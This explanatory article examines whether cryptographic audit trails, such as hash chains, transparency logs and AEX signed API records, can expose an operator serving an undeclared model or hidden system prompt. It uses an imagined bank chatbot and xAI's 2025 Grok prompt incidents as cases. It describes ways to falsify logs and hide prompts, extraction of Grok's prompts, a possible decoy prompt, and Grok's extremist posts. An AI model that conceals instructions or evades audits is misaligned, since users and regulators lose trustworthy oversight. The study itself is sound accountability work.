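# Can a cryptographic audit trail detect an AI operator who runs a different model or a hidden system prompt?

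## What an audit trail records and how an operator can falsify it

An audit trail for an AI system is a time-ordered record of what people asked the system, what it answered and how its operator had set it up. The operator, which many papers call the "provider", runs the model and writes the record. The entries carry cryptographic links that let a later reader detect changes to them, but these links do not expose an entry that was false when the operator wrote it. If an operator serves a cheaper model than the one it advertises, or gives the model an instruction that it does not declare, it can still log the advertised set-up, and every cryptographic check on the log will pass.

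*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) illustrates the need for such records with an imagined retail bank whose chatbot answers mortgage questions. Months later, a customer complains that the chatbot steered them to an unsuitable loan. The bank's compliance staff have to find out which version of the model was live that day, with which instructions and settings, and who had approved them. The paper also cites Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to log automatically so that regulators can check how those systems ran. A regulator or customer who suspects the bank has a harder problem than the bank's own staff, because the bank wrote the log and could have falsified it.

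### The settings behind one reply

The chatbot's configuration is everything besides the customer's question that shapes the reply. The table lists its parts for one mortgage question, roughly in the order they take effect.

| Part of the configuration | Where it enters the reply | An undeclared change |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Instructions that the operator places before the customer's question | A line telling the model to favour one loan |
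| Retrieval | Documents that the software fetches and adds, here the bank's rate sheet | An outdated or selective rate sheet |
| Tools | Programs the model may call, such as an affordability calculator | A calculator with different assumptions |
| Chat template | The frame that joins all this into one text and marks who is speaking | A frame that slips in extra text or drops earlier turns |
| Tokenizer | The step that cuts the text into tokens, the units a model reads | A tokenizer from another model |
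| Weights | The numbers learned in training, which give each possible next token a probability | A smaller, older or pruned model |
| Numerical precision | The number of bits for each weight and calculation | 4-bit weights in place of 16-bit ones |
| Sampling settings | The rule that picks each token from the probabilities | Unchecked draft tokens from a small model |
| Stop rules and reasoning budget | The limits on how long the model works and writes | Less reasoning before the answer |
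| Post-processing | Filters that block or rewrite the finished text | A cached reply to somebody else's question |

Most of the right-hand column comes from a catalogue of operator cheats in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for proving individual replies cryptographically. Song defines the configuration as one formal object, with separate components for the weights, number formats, tokenizer, templates, hidden text, sampling rule and stop rules. The catalogue covers cheats that save money, and Song notes that the visible text alone does not reveal them at low rates of substitution. A hidden system prompt can have a different motive, since a line that favours one loan makes the input slightly longer and so costs the bank a little more to run.

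A system prompt is "hidden" here when the log or the public record omits or misstates it. Privacy alone does not make a prompt hidden, and operators often have good reasons to keep one private.

Even an honest log may omit some items in the table. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording prompts, sampling settings, retrieval, tools and safety filters, but say they do not aim to keep every low-level setting, so numerical precision could easily be left out. Their open-source logging library ties replies only loosely to their configuration. For each request, the library stores the path, the response time, and hashes (short fingerprints) of the request and the response. It stores the configuration in separate entries, which the operator's own deployment software sends whenever something changes. In the library's training example, a developer types in the model's identifier as text.

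### How the cryptography works

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same data always gives the same value, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a SHA-256 value.

A commitment fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, write it as com = Commit(m; ρ), where m is the message and ρ is a random value. The commitment must be hiding, meaning com reveals nothing about m, and binding, meaning its author cannot feasibly open the same com to a different message. Hiding requires the random value. If the bank published the bare hash of a system prompt, outsiders who had seen all twenty drafts could hash each one and find the match.

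The operator creates a digital signature for the data with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly that data, but the data may still be false.

A hash chain puts the entries of a log in a fixed order. In the library from Ojewale and colleagues, each entry stores the hash of the entry before it, and its own hash covers both its content and that earlier value. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses the fixed word GENESIS. For three entries e₁, e₂ and e₃, with ‖ for joining two pieces of data:

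h₁ = H(GENESIS ‖ e₁)

h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂)

h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃)

Here is such a chain for the mortgage chatbot, with invented four-character values in place of real hashes.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, bank sets chatbot to model A, system prompt 7 | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:14, chatbot recommends a variable-rate loan | 7c1e | 40b9 |
| 3 | 09:20, customer asks for an appointment | 40b9 | e5d2 |

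After the complaint, someone at the bank changes "variable-rate" to "fixed-rate" in entry 2. An auditor then recomputes that entry's hash from 7c1e and the altered text, and gets 93fa. The log has 40b9, so the check fails at entry 2. If the editor has also replaced 40b9 with 93fa, the check fails at entry 3, which still lists 40b9 as the previous entry's hash. To hide the edit, the editor must also correct that field and recompute the last hash, which becomes, say, 1d07. The whole chain then verifies, and only somebody who wrote down the original last hash, e5d2, beforehand can detect the edit.

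Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, tested a chain of this type with 500 random trials each of editing, reordering, deleting and inserting entries, and verification flagged all 2,000. This result follows from how the chain is built, and Nakrani presents the trials as a check that the code works. Chaining is also fast, taking about 22 microseconds to write an entry and 1.2 seconds to verify 100,000. Nakrani states that tampering is guaranteed to be detected only if the system records events accurately when they happen and nobody who controls the storage recomputes the whole chain, but an operator under suspicion can break either condition.

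Checking a hash chain means going through every entry, which is slow for a large log. A Merkle tree is faster to check. It hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. For four entries with hashes a₁ to a₄, the root is H(H(a₁ ‖ a₂) ‖ H(a₃ ‖ a₄)). The proof that the third entry is in the tree consists of the entry itself, a₄ and H(a₁ ‖ a₂). The checker rebuilds the root from these and compares it with the published one. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) presents a log that Crosby and Wallach built this way. With 80 million events, the proof that one event was present took 3 kilobytes, where a plain hash chain might need 800 megabytes. The log can also produce a proof that a newer root still covers everything under an older one, unchanged.

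A transparency log is a public log that must be append-only and show everyone with access the same sequence of statements. The RFC Editor's *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, published in June 2026 as RFC 9943, is the current specification. An issuer signs a statement and submits it to the log, which must verify the signature before accepting the statement. The log then returns a receipt, a signed proof that the statement is in the log. Whoever runs the log decides whether to examine the content of statements, and the issuer may even submit them encrypted.

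### Four ways to tamper

An operator can falsify the log by editing a record, omitting one, showing different records to different people, or writing a false record in the first place.

Hash chains are meant to expose edits, but as the mortgage example shows, they also need a copy of the latest hash stored outside the operator's control. In external anchoring, the operator regularly sends the newest hash to a timestamping service, a transparency log or a blockchain, so any later rewrite of older entries conflicts with the anchored value. Entries newer than the last anchor can still be changed, so a shorter interval leaves fewer of them exposed. Anchoring also exposes truncation, which a chain alone does not, because the remaining entries still verify after the last hundred are removed. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a design for anchoring the records of AI agents,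 an append-only log inside the operator's own domain may show tampering but still requires trusting the operator. The paper also says that anchoring proves a record's existence and integrity, but not its truthfulness.

Omission is harder to catch, because a hash chain covers only what somebody put into it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof of this for AI agents, systems that act by calling other software. If an agent takes a forbidden action and the party under audit leaves it out of the log, the entries, signatures and anchored hashes are identical to those for an agent that never took the action. An auditor who sees nothing else cannot tell the two cases apart. The paper also cites a small experiment in which the experimenters planted 28 omissions and fabrications in logs. When the agent's own software kept the log, a hash chain over it flagged none of them.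 A log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

For a chatbot, the natural outside record is a receipt that the user keeps. The operator signs one with every reply, recording the time and hashes of the question and answer. If the log later lacks that exchange, the receipt proves the omission. For agents, *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service an agent calls sign the receipt and publish it in encrypted form to a transparency log, so that the evidence does not depend on the agent or the party running it. Either arrangement works only if someone compares the receipts with the log. Crosby and Wallach point out that a logger who knows nobody will audit an entry can safely tamper with it.

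An operator can also keep two logs, one for the regulator and one for customers, each with valid hashes, so checking either log alone does not reveal the deception. Readers can detect it by comparing the roots they have received, either directly or through a gossip protocol, in which computers pass the roots to one another. If two readers hold roots from different versions, they can demand a proof that the newer root extends the older one, which the operator cannot produce. This works only if at least one auditor is honest and users pass their roots on promptly.

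None of these remedies helps when an entry is false from the start. Suppose that at 09:14 a smaller model answers the customer and the bank logs model A. Nobody edits the entry afterwards, no entry is missing, and the regulator sees what the customer sees. The customer knows what they asked and what came back, and with a receipt they can prove either, so they can contradict a log that misstates the question or the answer. But nobody outside the bank saw the system prompt or the weights, so no outsider can contradict a false entry about those. Receipts of the kind that Figuera proposes narrow this gap a little, because an outside service can confirm a tool call that reached it, but no outside service takes part when the bank loads a set of weights.

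### What the hash check leaves out

The gap takes only a few symbols to state. Let x be the user's input and y the reply. Let c be the logged configuration, what the record says the operator ran, and let c′ be the served configuration, what the operator in fact ran. The log holds (x, c, y). The reply came from

y = F(x, c′, r)

where F is the whole process that produces a reply and r is the randomness in sampling. An auditor who verifies the entry tests whether

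h = H(h_prev ‖ x ‖ c ‖ y)

where h is the stored hash and h_prev the one before it. The served configuration c′ appears nowhere in that test. The result is the same whether c equals c′ or not.

The two-worlds argument applies directly here. The bank logs c in both worlds, but it runs c in one and c′ in the other. Many configurations can produce the same sentence, so even the reply may be consistent with both worlds. The mismatch can also happen by accident, for example if logging code reads the model's name from a settings file while an overloaded system sends the request to a server running a different model.

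Committing to a configuration in advance does not prove that the bank runs it. Because the commitment is binding, the bank cannot later open it to a different configuration, but it can still load a different one on its servers. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurance company whose model has passed an audit. To assure customers that it still uses that model, the company publishes a commitment to the model and provides a zero-knowledge proof for each answer that the committed model computed it. The proof reveals nothing else about the model. Without these proofs, customers would know which model the company had promised but not which one answered them.

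An operator can also sign a false record. Song calls a signed receipt "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect", and *AEX* (2026), a design for signed records of API calls, explicitly does not claim to prove the absence of hidden prompts. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which is about detecting the theft of a model's weights through its outputs, treats incorrect logging and later alteration of the log as separate attacks. It proposes Merkle trees over the inference records and the model files, but these protect the records only if the system wrote them correctly.

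A signed and anchored record is useful even when it is false, because the operator cannot later change what it declared. If a leaked file or a rerun of the request shows that c′ differed from c, the operator cannot claim to have declared c′ all along. RFC Editor makes the same point about transparency logs in general, writing that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable". The operator can be held accountable only once evidence about c′ arrives from another source.

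### Forward integrity

In a 1997 technical report, Bellare and Yee defined forward integrity, a property of logs on a machine that an intruder may later take over. If the takeover happens at time t, the intruder cannot change entries from before t without detection. The property does not protect entries made after t.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a practical scheme in 1998, and published the journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, in 1999. The logging machine starts out with a secret key A₀, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For entry number j it does the following:

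1. It encrypts the entry with a key that it derives from Aⱼ.
2. It extends a hash chain over the encrypted entries, which gives Yⱼ.
3. It computes Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ), a checksum that only someone with the key Aⱼ can produce.
4. It computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash", Aⱼ), and destroys Aⱼ.

The last step protects earlier entries because an intruder who breaks in after entry t finds only Aₜ₊₁ and cannot reverse the hash function to recover the earlier keys. Without those keys, the intruder cannot read old entries or forge replacements. The intruder can delete them, but the trusted machine will detect the deletion the next time the two machines are in contact.

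Schneier and Kelsey write that once an attacker takes over the machine, it "will write to the log whatever the attacker wants it to write". They add that their scheme would be unnecessary if the machine had a fast and reliable connection, because it could send each entry to the trusted machine at once. For a chatbot, this would mean streaming the log to a regulator in real time. The operator could no longer edit entries after the fact, but could still send the regulator a false configuration.

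Crosby and Wallach go further and distrust the logger from the start, but their design relies on separate clients to behave correctly while they insert events into the log. They concede that a malicious client "could insert garbage". A suspected AI operator, like the bank in the mortgage example, is both client and logger, since its servers generate the events and its logger stores them. In terms of forward integrity, the takeover happens at t = 0, so there are no earlier entries to protect.

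*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) describes logs on an organisation's own servers as "self-certifying", because the organisation that produces the log also controls the system that could modify it. The paper proposes adding a separate signer, security hardware that signs a certificate for each answer. The certificate covers the model's weights, its compression level and the version of the software that runs it, but has no separate field for the system prompt.

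## Grok's published system prompts, 2025

Outsiders can rarely compare the system prompt an operator declares with the one it uses, because most operators publish neither. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on its own site and on the social network X, is a partial exception. Changes to Grok's instructions caused three public scandals in 2025. xAI began to publish its system prompts after the second scandal, but it blamed the third on lines that it had never published.

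### February: an instruction about Musk and Trump

In late February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, users on X asked it who spread the most misinformation. With its "Think" setting on, Grok shows its chain of thought, the working text a model writes before its answer, and this text referred to an instruction not to mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025) adds that its reporter reproduced the behaviour once, but that Grok was mentioning Trump again by the morning of Sunday, 23 February. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* credits an X user called Wyatt Walls with screenshots of the instruction: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

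Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the instruction. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and pushed the change without asking anyone. He said xAI reverted it as soon as users pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved. He also said he was glad xAI kept its prompts open. At the time, being open meant only that xAI did not stop Grok from revealing its prompt. There was no official copy to compare with what Grok printed.

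This incident happened in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, misdated it to February 2024 in a 2025 grading sheet and repeated the error in the next edition. The sheet's source is Nolan's article of 24 February 2025, and xAI released Grok 3 only that month. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the correct year.

Euronews (2025) corroborated that the instruction was gone, and found in early March that Grok answered the misinformation question with "Elon Musk". The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests in which, by April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected other controls, such as further training of the model. Grok also searches the web and X, so different search results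 might explain the change too. A copy of the system prompt would not have shown which explanation was correct.

### May: the South Africa replies and the public repository

On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with text about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. One user who asked about a picture of a dog got a long reply on the subject, as did another who asked about a baseball player. Aric Toler, a reporter at the *New York Times*, documented the pattern that day, and Gizmodo and CNBC confirmed it.

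In a statement that VentureBeat printed in full, xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had circumvented its code review and made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt that directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised a round-the-clock monitoring team and new checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.

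The statement did not include the wording of the unauthorised instruction. The Decoder reproduces a version that Grok produced and the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci shared. Such extracts are useful evidence, but their reliability is disputed. In *Grok 4 Heavy Protects it's System prompt*, an online discussion from July 2025, the software developer Simon Willison argued that they are normally accurate because different people using different tricks recover the same text, and because models are very good at repeating text they have just been given. He added that he had yet to see an invented prompt that fooled people. Another participant objected that the real prompt could contain a decoy to show to curious users and an order to conceal the rest. Willison replied that somebody would eventually extract that order too. His argument works best for a prompt that stays in use for months. Platformer's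 *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes the May behaviour as lasting several hours, which left little time for independent extractions.

### What a published template leaves open

The files on GitHub are templates that mix fixed text with conditions and named blanks, which software fills in for each request. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) reproduces four of them as they stood on 16 May. The template for the Grok 3 chat assistant has blanks for the current date and for a response style chosen by the user. It also has a blank called dynamic_prompt, and any value the software supplies for it goes into the system prompt. The file doesn't limit what that value may be or identify who writes it.

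Let T be the published template and v the values that fill its blanks for one request. The model reads the finished prompt

p = T(v)

Suppose that the bank from the mortgage example used such a template. It could serve either of these:

p₁ = T(date = 16 May, dynamic_prompt = nothing)

p₂ = T(date = 16 May, dynamic_prompt = "Recommend the variable-rate loan")

Both cases use the same file faithfully, so the file's hash is the same. To tell them apart, an auditor needs v, or a hash of p for each request. There is no evidence that xAI used the blank to hide anything, and blanks like this have ordinary uses, such as switching on a new feature for some users.

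The template for the bot on X leaves a different gap. It gives the model the user's question and an analysis of the post from an earlier step, with instructions to base the reply on that analysis. Any instructions in the earlier step therefore affect the reply before this template is used.

### July: lines missing from the repository

On 6 July, at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time, xAI added lines to its public prompts instructing Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* reported the change and cautioned that xAI might have made others that were not public. On the morning of 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) covered the complaints about the new lines. That day Grok posted antisemitic remarks,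 praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI paused its replies in the evening.

Observers blamed the published lines of the system prompt for Grok's posts. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, connected the posts with the public change, and Willison's best guess on 10 July was the same.

Two days later, xAI instead attributed the behaviour to an update in code "upstream" of the bot, in a statement preserved in *Groks instructies*. It said the update was live for 16 hours and contained deprecated code that had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* puts the start at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, more than a day after the public change. xAI said it had traced the behaviour to three lines by running ablations, experiments that remove parts of the instructions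 to see which ones matter. Willison (2025) quotes the lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the other two were instructions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human.

Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the first of these lines did not appear in the history of the published prompts. If xAI's account is right, people who searched the repository for the cause blamed the wrong lines.

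The innocent explanation is that xAI updated the repository by hand and fell behind. Willison thought so, and asked xAI to make the repository update automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who took part in the online discussion, also said that the repository did not match the live system. The word "deprecated" fits this reading. If the lines dated from before May, when xAI opened the repository, its history would never have included them. xAI also quoted the lines itself, which it had little reason to do if it wanted to hide them.

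The suspicious explanation is that xAI deliberately kept some instructions out of the repository and disclosed these three only because it had to explain the scandal. The unpublished lines pushed Grok in the same direction as the ones xAI had published a day earlier, which makes it a little harder to believe that old text returned by accident.

The public evidence is compatible with both. Everything known about the three lines comes from xAI. No outsider has a verified copy of the full prompt from those 16 hours, so nobody outside the company can check whether other lines were missing too, or how long these three had been in use. Their role in the behaviour is also uncertain. Willison quotes a reader, Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt alone could cause it, because a small prompt change does not push other models into racism. The lines were hidden in the sense used here, whatever xAI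 intended, because the public record omitted them.

The same post by Willison also covered a separate report from that week, in which an anonymous user told Howard that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of the chatbot, would not show its system prompt. Willison later added that this might be a display bug, and then that Heavy might have been finding the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through web searches. Howard maintained that the blocking was intentional. The report has no bearing on whether the July lines were in the repository.

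### Would a transparency log have caught any of this?

For each event, the table compares how people noticed it with what a transparency log would have added if xAI had signed and timestamped every prompt it published and entered each one in the log.

| Event | How people noticed | What the log would have added |
|---|---|---|
| February: instruction about Musk and Trump | Users saw it in Grok's chain of thought and replies | Nothing, since xAI had not published the prompt |
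| 14 May: South Africa replies | Users and reporters saw replies that were off topic | Nothing, for the same reason |
| 6 July: "politically incorrect" lines | Reporters read them in the repository | Firmer proof of the text and its date |
| 7–8 July: three unpublished lines | Users saw antisemitic posts, and xAI later quoted the lines | No warning, but firmer proof afterwards that xAI had not published them |

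The log would have detected none of the three undeclared changes. Publishing the prompts earlier would not have helped much, because if the repository had existed on 14 May, it would presumably have contained the approved prompt while the bot ran the altered one. The log would then have certified the approved prompt.

The log would have strengthened evidence about what xAI declared. Git, the software behind GitHub, already links versions by their hashes, but the owner of a repository can rewrite its history, and whoever writes a version can choose its date. Willison had a coding agent turn Anthropic's published prompts into a Git history, with commit dates backdated to the days of publication. He did this only to make the changes easier to browse, but a company could backdate its own prompts in the same way. There is no sign that xAI did, but with a log, the finding that the July lines were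 missing would not depend on a history that xAI controls.

Automatic publication, as Willison proposed, would have done more. In February it could have exposed the instruction immediately if the employee used the normal route. In May the person responsible bypassed code review and might have bypassed the automatic export too. The July text came through upstream code, so an export of the template files could have missed it. A record of the finished prompt p, as the model received it, would have included that text, but xAI would have made that record too.

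People noticed the undeclared changes because Grok behaved strangely or printed its instructions. An instruction to favour one mortgage would cause neither off-topic replies nor a scandal, so finding it would take systematic testing.

### Voluntary publication in 2026

Publication works better for changes that an operator declares. On 15 July 2025 xAI posted its next corrections as public changes on GitHub, including a line telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI (Willison, *xAI*, 2025). The *New York Times* later compared successive prompts with Grok's answers and linked a shift to the right in July to new instructions dated 11 July (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). The published prompts also included a comment that a fix to "the underlying model" was in the works (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching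 for Musk's views*, 2025). That fix would be in the weights, so a repository of prompts could not confirm it.

The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, dates the repository's last update to December 2025. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the repository, also showed in mid-2026 that the last change was six months old. The Institute lists prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and its "Explain" feature, and text that xAI places before requests to its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Grok. The list does not include Grok's personas, such as its therapist and its conspiracy theorist. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website had exposed those prompts by mistake. The repository alone does not show whether the prompts stayed the same during the six months without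 an update or xAI stopped publishing them.

xAI's risk framework does not settle the matter. xAI (2025) describes system prompts there as a safeguard, used to make its models refuse dangerous requests and to tell them not to deceive users. But the framework's list of what the company "may publish" covers adherence to the framework, benchmark results, internal use of AI and staff surveys. It does not include prompts.

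The Institute grades nine companies and credits only xAI and Anthropic with publishing the prompts of deployed models. Anthropic has published prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024 and has committed to logging changes. Willison (2026) notes that the archive goes back to July 2024. The archive does not cover Anthropic's API, and it omits the descriptions of the tools Claude can call, which are also part of the model's input. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major lab to publish prompts for its chat products. By then, xAI had not updated its repository for about four months.

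Some companies that keep their chat prompts private publish those of their coding tools. Willison's *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”* links to the instructions for OpenAI's Codex and to the source code of Mistral's Vibe, which includes its prompts. But a company's servers can still add text to a request after it leaves the user's computer. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, without supplying it, and got the right one. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the correct date in French. He concluded that OpenAI was probably inserting a hidden prompt. A business's log of everything it sent to GPT-5 would not have included such a prompt.

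The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes beyond voluntary publication by committing signatories, under Measure 7.1, to include the system prompt in a Model Report. xAI has signed the chapter that contains this measure. xAI writes the report itself, so a regulator learns only which prompt the company declared.

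## AEX: signed records of API requests and responses

xAI's repository showed which templates the company had published on a given day, but nothing about what went into any single reply. Several designs from 2026 work at that finer level and attach a signed record to each exchange between a user and a model. One of them is AEX, short for Attestation EXtension, which Yongjie Guan of Zhejiang University of Technology described in *AEX* in March 2026. Guan took up a call for official ways to check an API, which Zhang and colleagues had made after auditing unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models.

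AEX adds one field, "attestation", to the requests and responses of a model's API. The client asks for an attestation in its request, and the response includes a signed object in the same field. The rest of the message keeps its usual form, so existing software continues to work. The signer, called the issuer, may be the operator or a gateway in front of the model. If the client marks the attestation as required, a service that cannot provide one should return an error instead of an unsigned response.

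### From a request to a hash

API requests are usually in JSON, a text format made of named fields. Two JSON texts can mean the same thing and still differ as text, for example:

{"temperature": 1.0, "model": "A"}

{"model":"A","temperature":1}

Software along the way often reformats JSON, and a hash of the raw text would then change for no good reason. AEX therefore first converts the request to a canonical form, which fixes the order of the fields, the spacing and the spelling of numbers. In canonical form, both examples become the second line. AEX then computes the request commitment

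q = H("AEX-REQ-V1" ‖ J(R, B, N))

where R is the request without its attestation field, B is the binding mode, N is an optional nonce and J puts all three into one canonical text. The tag at the front marks the hash as belonging to a request, so that nobody can pass it off as the hash of a reply.

The binding mode sets how much of the request the hash covers, and the client picks one of three:

- "full" covers every field.
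- "top_level_exclude" covers every field except those the client lists, such as a tracking number that a gateway is expected to add.
- "top_level_include" covers only the listed fields, and also records which of them were missing. If the client lists "tools" and sends none, a gateway that quietly adds a tool changes the hash.

A careless choice of which fields to hash weakens the record. If the mortgage customer's app omitted the field containing the conversation, a gateway could rewrite the customer's question and every check would still pass.

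The nonce is a random value that the client picks and the issuer repeats in the signed object. It helps the client recognise an old attestation attached to a new reply, and it keeps two identical questions from producing the same hash. Guan encourages nonces but does not require them. A nonce gives less privacy than the random value in a true hiding commitment, because anyone who holds the whole attestation also has the nonce and can hash likely questions until one matches.

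### Declared changes and streamed replies

Software between the user and the model may legitimately edit a request, for instance to fill in a default setting or add a safety instruction. AEX gives the edited request R′ a hash of its own, the effective-request commitment:

q′ = H("AEX-REQ-V1" ‖ J(R′, B, N))

The binding mode and the nonce must stay the same, so an intermediary cannot loosen the client's rule. Each intermediary signs a receipt containing its name and the hashes before and after its edit. The receipts must form an unbroken path from q to q′.

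For a reply O that arrives in one piece, the output commitment is simply

o = H("AEX-RESP-V1" ‖ J(O))

Chatbots usually stream their replies, sending the text in small chunks while the model is still writing. For these, AEX uses a hash chain that starts from the two request hashes and takes in one chunk at a time. With Cᵢ for the chunk in position i and n for the number of chunks:

s₀ = H("AEX-STREAM-V1" ‖ q ‖ q′)

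gᵢ = H("AEX-CHUNK-V1" ‖ i ‖ J(Cᵢ))

sᵢ = H(sᵢ₋₁ ‖ gᵢ)

o = sₙ

If nobody edited the request, the first line uses q instead of q′. Because the chain starts from the request, the same response to a different request gives a different result. The issuer signs q, q′, o and the nonce, and attaches the signed object to the last chunk. It can also sign checkpoints along the way, so a client whose connection breaks can still verify the part it received.

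A client fetches the issuer's public key from a fixed address on the issuer's website. The client also needs its own list of accepted issuers, because publishing a key there does not make an issuer trustworthy.

### One exchange with the mortgage chatbot

Suppose a customer's app reaches the bank's chatbot through a gateway run by a contractor. The app asks which loan suits a first-time buyer and chooses the "full" mode. The gateway adds the line "Warn that rates can change", signs a receipt and forwards the request to the bank's server, which streams an answer in three chunks. The values below are invented.

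| Step | Who does it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the original request (q) | App and gateway | 5a10 |
| Hash the edited request (q′) | Gateway and server | c3f7 |
| Sign a receipt for the edit | Gateway | from 5a10 to c3f7 |
| Start the chain (s₀) | Server and app | 08bd |
| Add "A variable-rate loan" | Server and app | 91e2 |
| Add "may suit you," | Server and app | 6f4c |
| Add "but rates can change." | Server and app | d7a5 |
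| Sign the final object | Server | 5a10, c3f7, d7a5, three chunks, nonce |

When the last chunk arrives, the app computes 5a10 from its own copy of the request. It runs the chain over the chunks it received, taking c3f7 from the signed object, and gets d7a5. It also checks both signatures and confirms that the gateway's receipt leads from 5a10 to c3f7. Everything matches, so AEX gives the reply the status "verified_complete".

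The app still has not seen the line the gateway added. The receipt can include a policy label but not the text. If the contractor later discloses the line, the customer can insert it into the original request, hash the result and compare that hash with c3f7.

These checks take very little time. Guan built a prototype and timed 100 successful exchanges in five scenarios, and the median verification time ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds. The prototype ran on one machine with a simulated model, so the figures don't include network delays or the load of a real service.

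### Three changes that the checks catch

A faulty or hostile network might drop the second chunk. The app then hashes the third chunk as if it were in position 2, and its chain ends in, say, b604. The signed object contains d7a5 and a count of three chunks, so the app reports the reply as tampered. If the network drops the last chunk instead, the signature is lost with it. AEX has a separate status for a stream that ends without a valid final signature, and another for one that breaks off after a valid checkpoint.

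In the second case, the gateway adds its line but signs no receipt. The bank's server treats the edited request as the original and signs c3f7 as the request commitment. This doesn't match the app's value, 5a10, so the app reports a request mismatch. The check also fails if a receipt has an invalid signature or ends at the wrong hash.

A month later, somebody at the bank changes "variable-rate" to "fixed-rate" in the stored answer. An auditor who runs the chain over the altered text gets 2e98 instead of d7a5. The editor can't hide the change by recomputing the chain, because the server's signature covers d7a5 and the editor can't sign 2e98 without the signing key.

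The bank, however, has the key, so it can compute a new chain over the altered answer and sign the result. Chueayen (2026), in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, a draft format for a simpler signed receipt, points out that the issuer also chooses the timestamp, so the new record can carry the old date. An auditor who sees only the bank's copy will find nothing wrong. If the customer's app kept the original object, the auditor has the bank's valid signatures on two different answers for the same request and nonce, which is much stronger evidence than a customer's screenshot. The app should save the public key along with the object, since issuers following AEX need to keep old keys available only for a limited time.

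### The same exchange with an undeclared prompt

Now suppose the bank's server computes c3f7 as before, then adds a second line, "Recommend the variable-rate loan", just before the model reads the request. The app's request still hashes to 5a10, and the gateway's receipt still leads to c3f7. The hidden line may change the model's answer, but the server hashes the answer it sends, so the chain also matches. Both signatures are valid, and the app again reports "verified_complete".

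The checks pass because every value in the record describes text that passed between the app, the gateway and the server, and the second line never left the server. In the notation used earlier, the served configuration c′ is not an input to q, q′ or o. The checks also pass if the bank serves a smaller model, because the app's request names model A and the hash covers that name, not the weights the server loads.

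Guan states that AEX does not prove "that no hidden prompt exists" or that a particular set of weights produced the answer. Guan designed it to protect against network attackers and dishonest intermediaries, and writes that if the issuer is malicious, the attestation proves only that this issuer signed the relation. If the bank also ran the gateway, it would hold both keys, and the gateway's receipt would give the customer no extra protection against the bank.

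The bank could also try to hide its line inside a declared change. With the contractor's help, the gateway could add both lines and label its receipt "rate warning". This is riskier for the bank because the hash of the edited request covers the hidden line, whereas a line that the server adds by itself leaves no such evidence. An auditor can demand the edited request, and the bank must then either hand over the real text or offer one that does not match its own signature.

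### Other ways to log an exchange

The two logging libraries described earlier record more about the system around a reply than AEX does, but they give the user less to keep.

| Design | What one entry covers | Where the configuration appears | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AEX* | One request and its reply | In the request and in declared edits to it | The issuer signs every reply |
| Ojewale and colleagues | One event in the life of the system, such as a training run, an approval or a request | In separate entries for each deployment or change of settings | Optional signatures |
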